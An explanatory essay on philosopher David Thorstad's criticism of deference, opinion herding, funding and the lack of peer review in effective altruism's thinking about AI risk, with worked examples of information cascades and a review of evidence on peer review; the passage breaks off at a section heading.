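# David Thorstad on deference and herding over AI risk in effective altruism

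## Who Thorstad is and what he objects to

David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can. Part of his criticism is that effective altruists trust a few prominent figures too readily and publish too much of their research without review by independent experts. He argues that this makes weakly supported claims look well established, including some about the danger from artificial intelligence.

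Effective altruism's introductory page, *Find the best ways to help others*, describes the movement as both a research project and a global community of people working to do good. Members choose careers and give away money according to what the research concludes, so errors in it can misdirect both. Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that worries about AI had shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from causes such as saving lives at about $5,000 each. That range looks high. The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, later went through the figures and put total AI safety spending in 2024 at about $180 million. About $136 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation close to the movement, which gave roughly twice as much to global health.

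Worry about existential risk motivates this spending. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical, the hosts define existential risks as threats that could "permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future". These include extinction, but also a worldwide tyranny that never ended. Effective altruists usually state such a risk as a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. For example, someone might have a 10% credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Many also have views on AI timelines, forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability.

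Hardly anyone can estimate existential risk from AI alone. An estimate draws on machine learning, economics and contested philosophy, and there is no series of past AI catastrophes to check it against. But a doctor choosing where to donate or a student choosing a degree has to decide now, so they ask what better-informed people think and often adopt the answer.

In *Deferring*, an essay written for the movement, Cotton-Barratt (2022) defines deferring as adopting someone else's view over your own independent view, or instead of taking the time to form one. People may defer because they think the other person knows better, which lets them "borrow the fruits of knowledge". They may also defer because they are formally or socially expected to, which helps a group coordinate. Cotton-Barratt considers both practices important and says each has benefits and drawbacks, while Thorstad writes mostly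 about the drawbacks.

### From Oxford to Vanderbilt

After a PhD at Harvard, Thorstad took a postdoctoral post in 2020 at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre for academic research on how to do the most good. There he worked with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, a former director of the institute. His work there included longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do today. It was "mostly a job" at first, he said on Into AI Safety, and he carried on because he thinks the idea is influential and worth getting right. He moved to Vanderbilt in 2023. He also studies bounded rationality, which concerns what reason requires of agents with limited time and thinking ability.

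In *New blog*, posted on 20 December 2022 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Thorstad (2022) announced a blog called Ineffective Altruism. He denied that he wanted to ridicule the movement or talk anyone out of it. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) wrote that the title had "hit much harder" than he intended and misled readers about the blog's seriousness. By May 2023 he had renamed it Reflective Altruism, but the web address did not change until 2024, so early links still carry the old name.

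Before starting his blog, Thorstad spoke at effective altruism conferences, consulted for Open Philanthropy and won prizes for posts on the EA Forum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which backs work on existential risk, later funded one of his papers on AI. But he says he is not an effective altruist. He has been reluctant to post his blog articles on the Forum himself, because he wants some distance from the readers he would have to answer to.

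He shares a good deal of moral theory with the people he criticises. In the 2023 update he lists views that he accepts or finds sympathetic:

- consequentialism, on which the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes;
- totalism, on which a population does better the greater its total welfare, summed over everyone who ever lives;
- expected value maximisation, the rule of weighting each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest sum;
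- fanaticism, a technical name for the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can beat the certainty of a modest one.

Thorstad (2024) recalls in *Blog update* that when he arrived in Oxford, many people thought this package led almost inevitably to longtermism. He has spent much of the time since arguing that it does not. He has few objections to the mild version of longtermism, on which making the long-term future go well is one important moral priority, but he argues against the strong version, on which it is by far the most important thing anyone can do now.

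He also thinks that effective altruists greatly overestimate existential risk, and he argues that high estimates would weaken the case for longtermism even if they were right. If every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same chance of extinction, r, then the expected value of the future is v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + … , which adds up to v(1−r)/r. With r at 20%, that is 4v. Eliminating this century's risk while leaving all later risks unchanged raises the total to v/r, or 5v. The gain is v, one century's worth, whatever the value of r.

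Someone who thinks that risk is high and will stay high cannot also claim that preventing extinction this century secures an astronomically valuable future. Future centuries could be worth more than this one, which changes the calculation, but Thorstad argues that pessimism about risk lowers the value of reducing it across a range of assumptions. He thinks the best way to avoid this conclusion is the "time of perils" hypothesis that risk is very high now, will soon fall by several orders of magnitude, and will then stay low for a very long time. He does not think anyone has given good reason to believe it.

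All this puts him closer to effective altruists than many of his academic colleagues are. Thorstad reports on the EA Forum that when journals reject his papers on the subject, it is usually because an editor or referee thinks the views he criticizes are too weak to deserve a reply.

### The Epistemics series

Thorstad's posts on deference belong to a series called Epistemics, which had ten parts by the end of 2025. Effective altruists use the word "epistemics" for the practices that shape knowledge, belief and opinion within a community. Part numbers below follow the recap in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025).

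| Part | Original date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 April 2023 | Introduction: funding, publication, deference and authority |
| 2 | 19 May 2023 | Examples |
| 3 | 24 June 2023 | Peer review |
| 4 | Between Parts 3 and 5 | The declining role of cost-effectiveness analysis |
| 5 | 29 July 2023 | The value of cost-effectiveness analysis |
| 6 | 7 October 2023 | Extraordinary claims |
| 7 | 2024 | Legitimate authority |
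| 8 | 2024 | Two types of decoupling (roughly, judging a claim apart from its context) |
| 9 | Between December 2024 and December 2025 | Irony as cover for views the author probably holds |
| 10 | 26 December 2025 | The "nontrivial probability gambit" |

Many readers find these posts as copies on the EA Forum, where the posting dates can mislead them about the order of the series. A Forum member, Eevee (2023), in *Epistemics (Part 2)*, linked to the second part on the day it came out. An account with no connection to Thorstad posted other copies, sometimes years late. It posted Part 6 on 5 January 2026, more than two years after the original.

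Part 2 of *Epistemics* (2023) gives the most concrete case of a claim passing from text to text. Several writers on engineered pandemics, among them the philosopher Toby Ord, cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as a group that wanted to destroy humanity. But Thorstad found in a book-length study by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton that the cult's founder expected to survive Armageddon with a band of followers, who would then rebuild civilisation. The difference matters to these writers' argument because they hold that killing everyone is vastly worse than killing nearly everyone. Thorstad's impression is that authors repeated the example by rote. That seems fair, although a handful of texts about one cult is a small sample, and the subject is biological weapons, not AI.

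In Part 6 of *Epistemics* (2023), Thorstad discusses the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. His two case studies are the economist Robin Hanson on UFO sightings and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very influential writer on AI risk, on the monetary policy of the Bank of Japan. He then asks whether effective altruists' claims about existential risk and rapid AI growth meet the same standard. He doesn't try to answer that question there, and lapses about UFOs and central banking can't establish whether those claims meet it.

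In Part 10, Thorstad discusses a reply he often meets when critics say that some large claim about the future lacks support. Defenders answer that even a 1% chance of its being true is enough, given the stakes. Thorstad calls this the nontrivial probability gambit and objects that 1% is a lot. Countless incompatible stories about the far future have to share the available probability, so most of them must get almost none. For example, he would give less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols for ever. Giving a specific claim 1% therefore requires evidence. Repeating the move also weakens an argument, since three independent assumptions with a 1% chance each have only a one-in-a-million chance of all being true.

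The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes as an example, replied in the comments on the Forum copy of Part 10 that people reasonably differ over which claims are implausible to begin with. He added that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone else. Yetter-Chappell is right that "antecedently implausible" is itself a judgement that needs defending. But his objection does not affect the arithmetic of repeated use, provided the assumptions are separate and all have to hold.

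Thorstad makes his case about deference almost entirely in blog posts, and he has been frank about their limits. In the part on peer review, he says that an average post takes him perhaps four hours, goes through no vetting, and concerns a subject on which he is not among the foremost experts. He says an average paper takes perhaps four months and has to get past expert referees, and that he is among the foremost experts on its subject. He also offered his opening remarks on deference as a preview of topics to come, not as a full defence. His academic papers deal with the arguments for longtermism and AI risk, not with whom effective altruists trust.

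### Three claims that come apart

Thorstad is sympathetic to three separate charges: that effective altruists defer too much, that they defer to the wrong people, and that their estimates of AI risk are too high. Any one of these could be true even if the other two were false, and evidence for one may not support the others, though readers of the blog can easily confuse them.

Suppose effective altruists found the best forecaster in the world, who puts the risk from AI at 5%, and a hundred of them simply repeated the figure. They would be deferring too much, even though they chose well and 5% may be exactly right. A hundred and one people would appear to agree when only one had worked out an estimate, and nobody would be looking for anything the forecaster had overlooked.

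Deferring to the wrong people is a different mistake from deferring too much. A newcomer who knows no machine learning ought to rely heavily on others, so she may be deferring the right amount even if she wrongly picks her authority by fame instead of track record. That mistake won't necessarily make her too worried about AI, since many famous people are complacent about it.

The estimates could be too high even if nobody in the community deferred to anyone else. A hundred people could think through the same arguments separately and all miss the same subtle flaw. Or the people who found the arguments frightening might be the ones who stayed to work on the problem, which would raise the field's average estimate. Telling such people to think for themselves wouldn't help, because they already do. They would need better arguments, which Thorstad tries to supply in his papers.

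Evidence that effective altruists defer heavily therefore doesn't show whether the resulting risk estimate is too high or too low. If they all stopped deferring, their average estimate might go up. To conclude from how they form beliefs that they exaggerate the risk, Thorstad also needs the premise that the people they trust are more alarmed than the evidence warrants. He argues for that separately, partly from the record of leading figures and partly by examining particular risk estimates.

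Thorstad wants effective altruists to defer less to one another and more to academic experts. In the opening post he suggests that they might owe more deference to traditional scholarship. In Part 6 he faults Yudkowsky for trusting economics blogs over a central bank, and calls the episode a good illustration of "the value of epistemic modesty". Much of his case therefore depends on whether academic experts are better guides to AI than effective altruists are.

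## Trust in leading figures and how opinion converges

Thorstad sketches his argument about authority in a few paragraphs of the opening post of his Epistemics series. He grants that effective altruism is in many ways democratic, since anyone can post on the EA Forum and get a response. But the movement also has celebrities, and members are much more likely to read and believe them than someone unknown. He thinks that too much trust in authority could do harm in three ways:

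1. False or poorly supported claims may go unchallenged.
2. Opinion may converge prematurely.
3. Writers may begin to cite an authority's opinion as though it were evidence.

Thorstad asserts only that people believe celebrities more, and offers the three harms as possibilities. Those harms could arise whoever the celebrities are, because even an excellent judge makes mistakes that somebody needs to catch. The harms can also make one another worse. A newcomer who sees the same claim, with a citation, in five texts has some reason to believe it, but much less if all five citations lead back to one person's hunch.

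Thorstad considers separately whether particular figures deserve their authority. He wrote a 2024 post, Part 7, about legitimate authority.

### How much effective altruists defer

The evidence that effective altruists defer heavily is mostly testimony. In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey Savoie (2022) reports that he often talks to highly involved members who defer on major questions, such as which cause or career to choose, without having looked into them. Savoie has met many effective altruists as a co-founder of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, but he doesn't say how many of them defer in this way.

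In *The problem of graceful deference*, a researcher recalls how, around 2016, they explained why they worked on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. They would give a long chain of reasoning that ended with control over the values of AI. They now wish they had said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that". The long answer would have led listeners to believe that two people had independently judged the work important, when there may have been only one.

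Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked Savoie which other cultures he was comparing effective altruism with. Kokotajlo suggested that graduate students and law students may defer just as much, and that effective altruists may be more likely to say so. A commenter, Judith, replied that the movement defers a lot by its own standards. Kokotajlo agreed and said that more people in the movement should defer less, particularly on AI timelines, a subject he knows well.

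Stefan Schubert, another commenter, thinks many effective altruists defer too little. He argues that people generally give their own beliefs too much weight and that effective altruists have probably not corrected for this enough. Asked for examples, he said he could not give any that would prove the point, because whether someone deferred too little depends on what you think of their decision. Anyone who says that effective altruists defer too much faces the same difficulty.

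Schubert also argued that very smart people have usually thought about the movement's practices for longer than its critics. Savoie replied that hours of thought are a weak guide, because an institute may hire people who already hold certain views, and because many members assume that someone has compared the causes more carefully than anyone has.

A survey could provide better evidence than these impressions by asking members to estimate AI risk before and after they learn what leading figures think, or by checking whether members' estimates move when a leader's does. The spread of published estimates is also relevant, since people who copy one another closely should have similar numbers.

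Cotton-Barratt recommends that people defer heavily when they are starting to learn an established subject, or when they need a good answer on a topic they don't intend to master. But he excludes fields that have no agreed measure of progress, such as the choice between causes, and says he is more confused about what to advise there.

Savoie thinks people should defer less as they gain experience. In Savoie's view, a newcomer with a settled career does well to give 10% of his income to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, but someone who has worked full time in the movement for years should think through the choice of cause herself. So neither writer gives an experienced member much justification for taking it on trust that AI risk deserves priority.

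### Information cascades

Thorstad's opening post does not explain how trust in authority would make opinion converge too early. One possible mechanism is the information cascade, which the economist Abhijit Banerjee described in a 1992 paper and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described in another that year. Once a cascade starts, people who see what others chose before them rationally ignore their own evidence, so those who come later learn nothing new from their choices.

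Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and people decide one after another whether to back it. Each person has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. Everyone can see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first person follows their own evidence. If the second person's evidence supports the same choice, they make that choice too. If it supports the other choice, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

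Suppose the first two people both back the claim, and the third has evidence against it. If the claim is true, the chance that the first two both back it is 2/3 × (2/3 + ½ × 1/3), or 5/9. If it is false, the chance is 1/3 × (1/3 + ½ × 2/3), or 2/9. Their choices therefore favour the claim by 5 to 2. The third person's evidence counts against it by 2 to 1, which leaves odds of 5 to 4 in favour, so the third person backs the claim despite their own evidence.

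The fourth person can work out that the third would have backed the claim whatever their evidence was. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third, faces the same odds of 5 to 2, and also backs the claim. Everyone after them does the same.

If the first two people make opposite choices, they cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. Each pair therefore has a 5/9 chance of starting a cascade on the right answer, a 2/9 chance of starting one on the wrong answer and a 2/9 chance of starting neither. In the long run, the crowd settles on the wrong answer with probability (2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9), which is 2/7, or about 29%.

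One person alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so a line of a thousand people is barely more accurate than its first member. If 11 people each voted on their own evidence, the majority would be wrong only about 12% of the time. There is a 95% chance that a cascade has begun by the time four people have chosen.

Nobody in the example is foolish or servile, but the resulting consensus is fragile because the odds from other people's choices stay at 5 to 2 however many join. If someone publishes one new piece of contrary evidence of the same strength, the odds drop to 5 to 4, and the next person whose own evidence is contrary will follow that evidence instead of the consensus. One public objection can therefore matter a great deal, which is a good reason to care whether anyone challenges leading figures.

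### Copied credences

The basic model fits effective altruism poorly because effective altruists publish arguments and credences as well as choices. If the first person announces a credence of 67% and the second announces 50%, the third can work out that their evidence pointed in opposite directions. If everyone reported exactly, no evidence would go missing, no cascade would start, and the group's estimate would tend to improve with each new person. Real arguments are less exact, but readers can at least check them.

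However, readers can reintroduce much of the error if they count copied credences as independent. Suppose one person finds evidence that favours a claim by 2 to 1, and ten others adopt the resulting 67%. A reader who treats these as eleven separate findings will multiply the odds to get 2,048 to 1 and become 99.95% confident, though the evidence still justifies only 67%.

Treating independent views as copies is also a mistake, so you have to know where someone's credence came from to know what to do with it. Emrik, who commented on Savoie's post, pointed out that splitting the difference with an equally rational person can move you the wrong way. Say two people both start at 50%, and separate evidence takes one to 80% and the other to 67%. If they average, they get about 73%. But multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 and 2 to 1 gives 8 to 1, so both should end up at about 89%.

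For this reason some effective altruists distinguish an independent impression, what a person would believe on their own evidence, from the belief they hold after taking other people's views into account. A probability such as "10%", given without a label, could easily be either. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an EA Forum post, thinks that agreement on the distinction began to form in readers' comments on a 2008 post by the software developer Hal Finney about naming beliefs. Another commenter on the Forum post often reports both kinds of credence but had never connected them with the words "impressions" and "beliefs".

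*Tools for deferring gracefully* addresses the same problem by advising people to name the person they are deferring to, and to separate what they have added themselves from what they took from that person. Cotton-Barratt explains that people might not do this because senior people like to find that others have reached their views independently, which they take as a sign of good judgement. Junior people therefore have an incentive to present borrowed views as their own.

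Emrik was more optimistic in a comment on Cotton-Barratt's essay. He argued that people in the movement mostly defer to people of higher status, which limits the loops in which a belief returns to its source and looks like new support. That would help with double counting, but a cascade can form without loops. In the worked example, everyone looks only at those who came before, and the group still gets stuck because later members never reveal their own evidence.

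Thorstad raises a different worry about credences in his opening post, where he asks whether the habit of stating them makes authors look more certain than they are, or pushes the community towards agreement it hasn't earned. In comments on the EA Forum, he explains that he leaves his own probabilities out of his academic papers because his arguments don't adequately support any particular number. He says that referees would make him remove them anyway, and that his academic readers "don't care a whit for what I think".

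Leaving out the number gives readers nothing to copy, but it also hides how much two authors disagree. Publishing the number and saying where it came from seems better.

### Trusting one's own group

Effective altruists could avoid premature convergence simply by giving one another's opinions no more weight than anyone else's. Philip Trammell, an economist, writes in *Ingroup Deference* that he long took this approach to questions without a consensus. He feared an echo chamber like the one in which environmentalists came to believe that nuclear power was more dangerous than most experts think. But effective altruists had arguably been ahead of most people on Covid and AI progress, and he wanted a rule that didn't treat this as coincidence.

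Thorstad starts from a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people begin with the same probabilities, update them rationally on what they learn, and both know this about each other, they can't openly go on disagreeing. If one of them knows more, the other will revise their opinion after hearing that person's, without having to learn the details. So a difference in information can't fully explain a lasting disagreement. The two people must also differ, or suspect that they differ, in their starting assumptions or in how well they reason.

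Trammell applies this to Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg, who disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People sometimes say they can safely side with Yudkowsky because Zuckerberg hasn't engaged with the arguments. Trammell replies that Zuckerberg's doubt is also evidence, since Zuckerberg knows what Yudkowsky thinks and still isn't persuaded. The more expert you think Yudkowsky is, the more his failure to persuade Zuckerberg should count. Discarding that evidence is "an easy path to an echo chamber".

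But Thorstad also rejects automatic deference to the majority, which he considers another way of taking sides. He recommends looking at how effective altruists formed their view. If they started with ordinary beliefs and changed them after doing research, an observer should move towards their view. If their beliefs were unusual from the start, the observer should move back towards what other people think.

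In Thorstad's worked example, half the population are sceptics, who initially give some event a probability of 1/3, and half are enthusiasts, who initially give it 1/2. A researcher investigates. There is a 1/10 chance that her findings justify raising the probability by 1/6, a 1/10 chance that they justify lowering it by 1/6, and an 8/10 chance that they are uninformative. She then announces a probability of 1/2.

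She could be a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the second is eight times as likely. Someone who hears her announcement without knowing which she is should therefore raise their own probability by only 1/9 of 1/6, or 1/54, which is less than two percentage points. Someone who hears the same announcement and knows that she started as a sceptic should raise it by the full 1/6, or about 17 points, which is nine times as much.

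This is a better rule than blanket trust or distrust, and it gives Thorstad part of what he wants. An effective altruist who began as a sceptic about AI risk and changed their mind after studying it provides much stronger evidence than one who joined the movement because they were already alarmed. Newcomers can rarely tell the two apart, so the rule is most useful to people who have followed the debate for years.

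### Yudkowsky and the Bank of Japan

Thorstad gives Yudkowsky as an example of a leading figure who may not merit such trust. In the opening post, Thorstad says that Yudkowsky has a record of "bombastic and inaccurate predictions" and has contradicted scholars because of elementary confusions. Yet effective altruists take Yudkowsky seriously when he says that humanity has lost to AI and should focus on "dying with dignity". Thorstad details one such case in Part 6 of *Epistemics*.

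In his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky attacks "modest epistemology", the view that people should hesitate to trust their own reasoning when others disagree. One of his two opening examples is the Bank of Japan. He says its monetary policy was so tight before Haruhiko Kuroda became governor in 2013 that it cost the country trillions of dollars. He was confident of this because he had read economics bloggers, especially Scott Sumner. As confirmation, he says that real GDP, which had been falling, grew by 2.3% immediately after Kuroda began to expand the money supply.

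Thorstad relies on Matthew Barnett, who checked the official figures. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% that year, and Barnett saw no significant change in the trend after Kuroda arrived. Unemployment fell, but no faster than before. Sumner believes that the new policy raised real GDP, but says that "trillions of dollars" seems excessive.

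Thorstad concedes that Yudkowsky may have been right that the bank was making a mistake, but shows that he overstated the size of the mistake and was far too sure of it. It seems fair to hold this against Yudkowsky, because he chose the case himself to illustrate when to trust one's own judgement over the experts'. But it is one case, from economics, and a track record should include successes as well as failures.

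The episode also counts against Thorstad's worry that the claims of celebrities go unchallenged. He himself notes that Yudkowsky's claim drew criticism on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky helped to found.

Thorstad also asks whether people should amplify leading figures whom they suspect of being wrong. There can be good reasons to do so, since an influential mistake needs public discussion. But audiences tend to take promotion as agreement. An organiser who invites a famous speaker without mentioning their own doubts withholds evidence that could break a cascade. They could avoid most of this problem by stating the doubts.

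### The case for the leaders

Defenders of the movement's leadership can point to people other than Yudkowsky. A blogger who works for Forethought, a research organisation close to the movement, wrote the 2026 post *Effective altruism has very good epistemics*. The blogger used to wonder whether members had adopted the central ideas mainly because others held them, and whether anyone had done enough research before ranking engineered pandemics above nuclear war.

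Getting to know the leaders changed the blogger's mind. The post describes the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both prominent in the movement from its early days, as brilliant and meticulous. The blogger says MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* took more than a decade of full-time work. The post advises readers to treat a remark in a talk by either philosopher as an expert's considered conclusion.

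This is some evidence that Ord and MacAskill think hard before they speak, but it does not show how many other people have checked their conclusions. The blogger, who warmly defends the movement's thinking, would not trust themselves to work out alone which existential threats are greatest, and adds, "It is a good thing that I do not have to." That admission of deference is as frank as anything in Savoie's post.

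The blogger also appeals to the movement's record. Effective altruists said that AI would be a very big deal when most people were sceptical, and they warned about pandemics before Covid. They deserve credit for the AI prediction, but it doesn't show that they are right that AI may kill everyone. Public health agencies had also been planning for pandemics for decades.

Commenters objected to other items on the list. The blogger counts the widespread acceptance of longtermism as a success because the blogger thinks longtermism is correct. Clara Torres Latorre replied that longtermism is a commitment to certain values, and that citing it as proof of good thinking assumes the conclusion. The blogger also says that Donald Trump's cuts to USAID, the American aid agency, vindicated the movement's concern for health aid. Another commenter thought the cuts counted against the movement, because critics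 had long accused effective altruists of neglecting the politics of aid.

The blogger answers that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and major donor who turned out to be a fraudster, fooled most people and the markets too. That is true, but a community that relies so much on judging its leaders' character should find it uncomfortable.

The blogger concedes that effective altruists have imported "an unfortunate number of implausible beliefs" from the rationalist community, and that many hold them with extreme confidence. Yudkowsky is among the most influential members of that community. The blogger and Thorstad may disagree less about whether he deserves his authority than their overall views suggest.

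People can doubt the leaders without doubting AI risk. The AI safety researcher who wrote *Against EA-Community-Received-Wisdom on Practical Sociological Questions* puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, but is inclined to discourage effective altruists from putting much trust, if any, in the movement's leaders, its other members or the EA Forum. One reason is that the researcher thinks the community is wrong about practical questions of how to find the truth, such as how much peer review helps.

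## Funding, publication and peer review

Thorstad argues that effective altruists may keep hearing the same opinions because of how the movement funds and publishes research, as well as because of prominent figures. Much of its work appears on its own forums, blogs and podcasts, where no outside expert vets it. He says academics who come across this work tend to judge it substandard and stop reading. Effective altruists then get little expert criticism and rely even more on one another. Thorstad says almost any faculty member at a leading university would confirm that academics have a low opinion of the work, but he cites no survey to support this.

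Thorstad opens his post on peer review with a passage from *Doing EA Better*, an essay by a group calling themselves ConcernedEAs. They complain that the movement favours unreviewed posts by prominent members who have little relevant expertise and often ignore the scholarship on their subject. ConcernedEAs would accept either peer review or a "genuinely equivalent" process, so long as the experts come from outside the movement, while Thorstad trusts traditional peer review.

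### What money buys

When Thorstad began the series in 2023, effective altruists had billions of dollars in pledged funding, down from tens of billions. He thinks this money distorts research in three ways.

Effective altruists have set up institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and offered $100,000 in prizes for papers at a single conference symposium. Thorstad thinks this spending gives an air of respectability to a movement that often relies more on blogs than on scholarship.

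Money also changes which topics people study. Thorstad thinks existential risk and AI safety quickly became research priorities because funders would pay for them, rather than because scholars considered them the most important subjects. A research-only job at a rich institute can attract someone who would rather study something else.

Finally, funding distorts the opinions that researchers publish. Some may flatter their funders on purpose, but the distortion doesn't require dishonesty. Funders reward work that they find convincing, and the people who wrote it can then afford to continue.

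Thorstad gives the size of some prizes but does not measure their effects. His claim about topics is the easiest to believe, since research funders generally want to change what people study. Whether that counts as a distortion depends on whether AI risk deserved more attention, which the two sides dispute.

A bias in opinions would matter more and is harder to show. Comparing the conclusions of researchers whom the movement funds with those of similar researchers whom it doesn't wouldn't settle the question, because people who already fear AI are more likely to apply for the money. Thorstad's own career is a partial counterexample, because an institute close to the movement employed him while he was developing his case against strong longtermism. But one critic's experience can't show how the funding affects other researchers.

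### Journals, forums and foundations

Thorstad compares academic review with the feedback that effective altruists get on blog posts and on reports from foundations such as Open Philanthropy.

| | Academic journal | Forum or blog post | Foundation report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | A scholarly publisher with specialist editors | A venue that often serves a single cause | The foundation that paid for the research |
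| Timing | Before publication | Mostly afterwards, in comments | Before publication, if at all |
| Reviewers | Usually at least two specialists with PhDs | Anyone who wants to comment | People the foundation picks, often with thinner records than a journal's referees |
| Anonymity | Authors don't know who the reviewers are | Commenters write in public | Authors often know who the reviewers are |
| Power | Reviewers advise editors, who can reject the work or demand changes | None | Very little, since the foundation has in effect already decided to publish |

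Thorstad thinks reviewers who give their names will soften their criticism, particularly if they hope for more paid work from the foundation. In *Peer Review*, Ware (2008) surveyed 3,040 academics and found that 47% would be less willing to review for a journal that disclosed their names to authors. This partly supports Thorstad, but Ware also mentions studies in which revealing reviewers' names to authors made no difference to the quality of the reviews.

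Citation habits can make the lack of outside review worse. Thorstad says writing outside academia often contains fewer citations, many of them to other unreviewed work. He warns that overlapping citations among "similarly-motivated authors" could create a false sense of consensus, since several references may lead back to one person's guess.

Thorstad doesn't count how often this happens, and his best example is the one about Aum Shinrikyo. Referees may help, since 78% of the academics in Ware's survey said review had turned up missing or inaccurate references in their last published paper. But a referee who asks for more references may not notice that several share one origin.

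### How well peer review works

Thorstad defends peer review on the grounds that "the system works", relying partly on what academics think of it. In Ware's survey, 93% of respondents disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, 85% said it greatly helps scientific communication, and 83% said that without it there would be no control. About 90% thought it had improved their own last paper, and 64% said it had found scientific errors in that paper.

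These figures show less enthusiasm than they seem to. People can reject abolition and still want large changes. Only 32% thought the current system was the best achievable, while 36% disagreed. About 90% of the authors surveyed were also reviewers. A consortium of publishers' associations paid for the survey, so readers who share Thorstad's suspicion of funders have reason to be a little wary of it.

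Thorstad's next piece of evidence comes from the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, who studied 137,215 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded from 1980 to 2008. (Thorstad's post mistakenly gives the end date as 2005.) Expert panels had given each proposal a percentile score, and Li and Agha checked whether the scores predicted the research's later results. They controlled for field, year, and the applicant's publications, past grants, career stage and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents.

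So the panels noticed something that an applicant's CV didn't reveal, but they were far from reliable at judging individual grants. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data for only the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better, the range in which proposals now compete. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH could have funded only half of these grants and had chosen by score, a grant from the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of funding, compared with 50% in a lottery.

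The two results are compatible, because citations vary so much from grant to grant that a real difference in averages is a poor guide to any one of them. Fang and his co-authors also accept that reviewers can tell sound proposals from seriously flawed ones. That skill is more useful for Thorstad's purposes, since he thinks much of the movement's work would fall below minimal standards. Li and Agha, however, found no evidence that good scores helped to screen out research that few people later cited. They studied only funded grants, so the panels may already have rejected the worst proposals.

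Journal referees judge a finished paper, not just a proposal. Thorstad cites David Card and Stefano DellaVigna, who followed papers submitted to four leading economics journals and found that the more strongly referees had recommended a paper, the more citations it later received. Publication in a leading journal itself brings citations, but Thorstad points out that citations tracked the strength of the recommendation as well as the journal's final decision.

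This shows that reviewers can predict what other researchers will cite, which is different from predicting what is true. Referees and the people who later cite a paper usually come from the same field, so a mistake they share could raise both the paper's scores and its citations. A group whose members constantly cite one another will produce many citations for its errors, which is Thorstad's complaint about effective altruists.

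A more direct test is to plant errors in a paper and count how many reviewers find. Ware describes an experiment in which Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the BMJ, a medical journal, put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded found two on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. It would be interesting to give the same paper to readers of the EA Forum and count the errors they found.

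Peer review is also slow. Editors in Ware's survey reported an average of about 130 days between submission and acceptance, with the longest waits in the humanities and social sciences. A paper on what current AI systems can do may be out of date by then. Ware also cites evidence that reviewers favour positive results and show biases based on nationality, language and specialty.

I would still expect a claim that has survived good referees to be more reliable than a similar claim on a blog.

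 But the evidence for this is thinner than Thorstad's confident summary suggests.

### The Conjecture critique

Thorstad's example of what happens without review is Conjecture, a London AI safety company that had raised about $10 million, mostly from venture capitalists. In June 2023, two anonymous authors argued on the EA Forum that most of its public research was of low quality. They doubted that all of it together would make an acceptable workshop paper, which needs less novelty than a full conference paper. They noted that Conjecture had published no peer-reviewed articles and advised it to start reviewing its work internally, which Thorstad calls "a very minimal demand".

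Conjecture's managers called the critique "a hit piece" that contained inaccuracies and dealt with outdated strategies, and they declined to answer it line by line. Thorstad reports their refusal and says it "does not look good". He does not mention that they also agreed their research output had been weak and said they had already admitted this in public. He describes Conjecture as "EA-sponsored", although the critics wrote that it had largely failed to raise money from the movement's prominent funders.

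A commenter defended Conjecture's practice of publishing early. He argued that it lets others criticise preliminary findings sooner, and that holding exploratory work to conference standards would push AI safety towards small, safe projects. That is a good reason to publish rough work, provided the authors make clear how rough it is. The critics complained partly that Conjecture had not made this clear.

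The critique was itself an unrefereed Forum post. Its authors knew the field, wrote anonymously, showed a draft to Conjecture and to experienced researchers, and made changes in response. They did much of what Thorstad wants referees to do, but only after the work they criticized had been published, so they could not block it.

Conjecture may not be typical, since much technical AI safety research is ordinary machine learning, which researchers often submit to conferences where anonymous referees can reject it. Arguments about whether AI will cause a catastrophe are more likely to appear as posts or reports. In a later Forum discussion, a researcher with about ten AI-related publications said that most of the ten most published authors on global catastrophic risk have some connection with effective altruism. Another member replied that papers on AI risk generally assume some probability of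 human-level AI without examining the technical obstacles to it. Neither they nor Thorstad estimated what share of AI safety work is peer reviewed, so it is unclear how much of the field his complaint covers.

### When an editor says no

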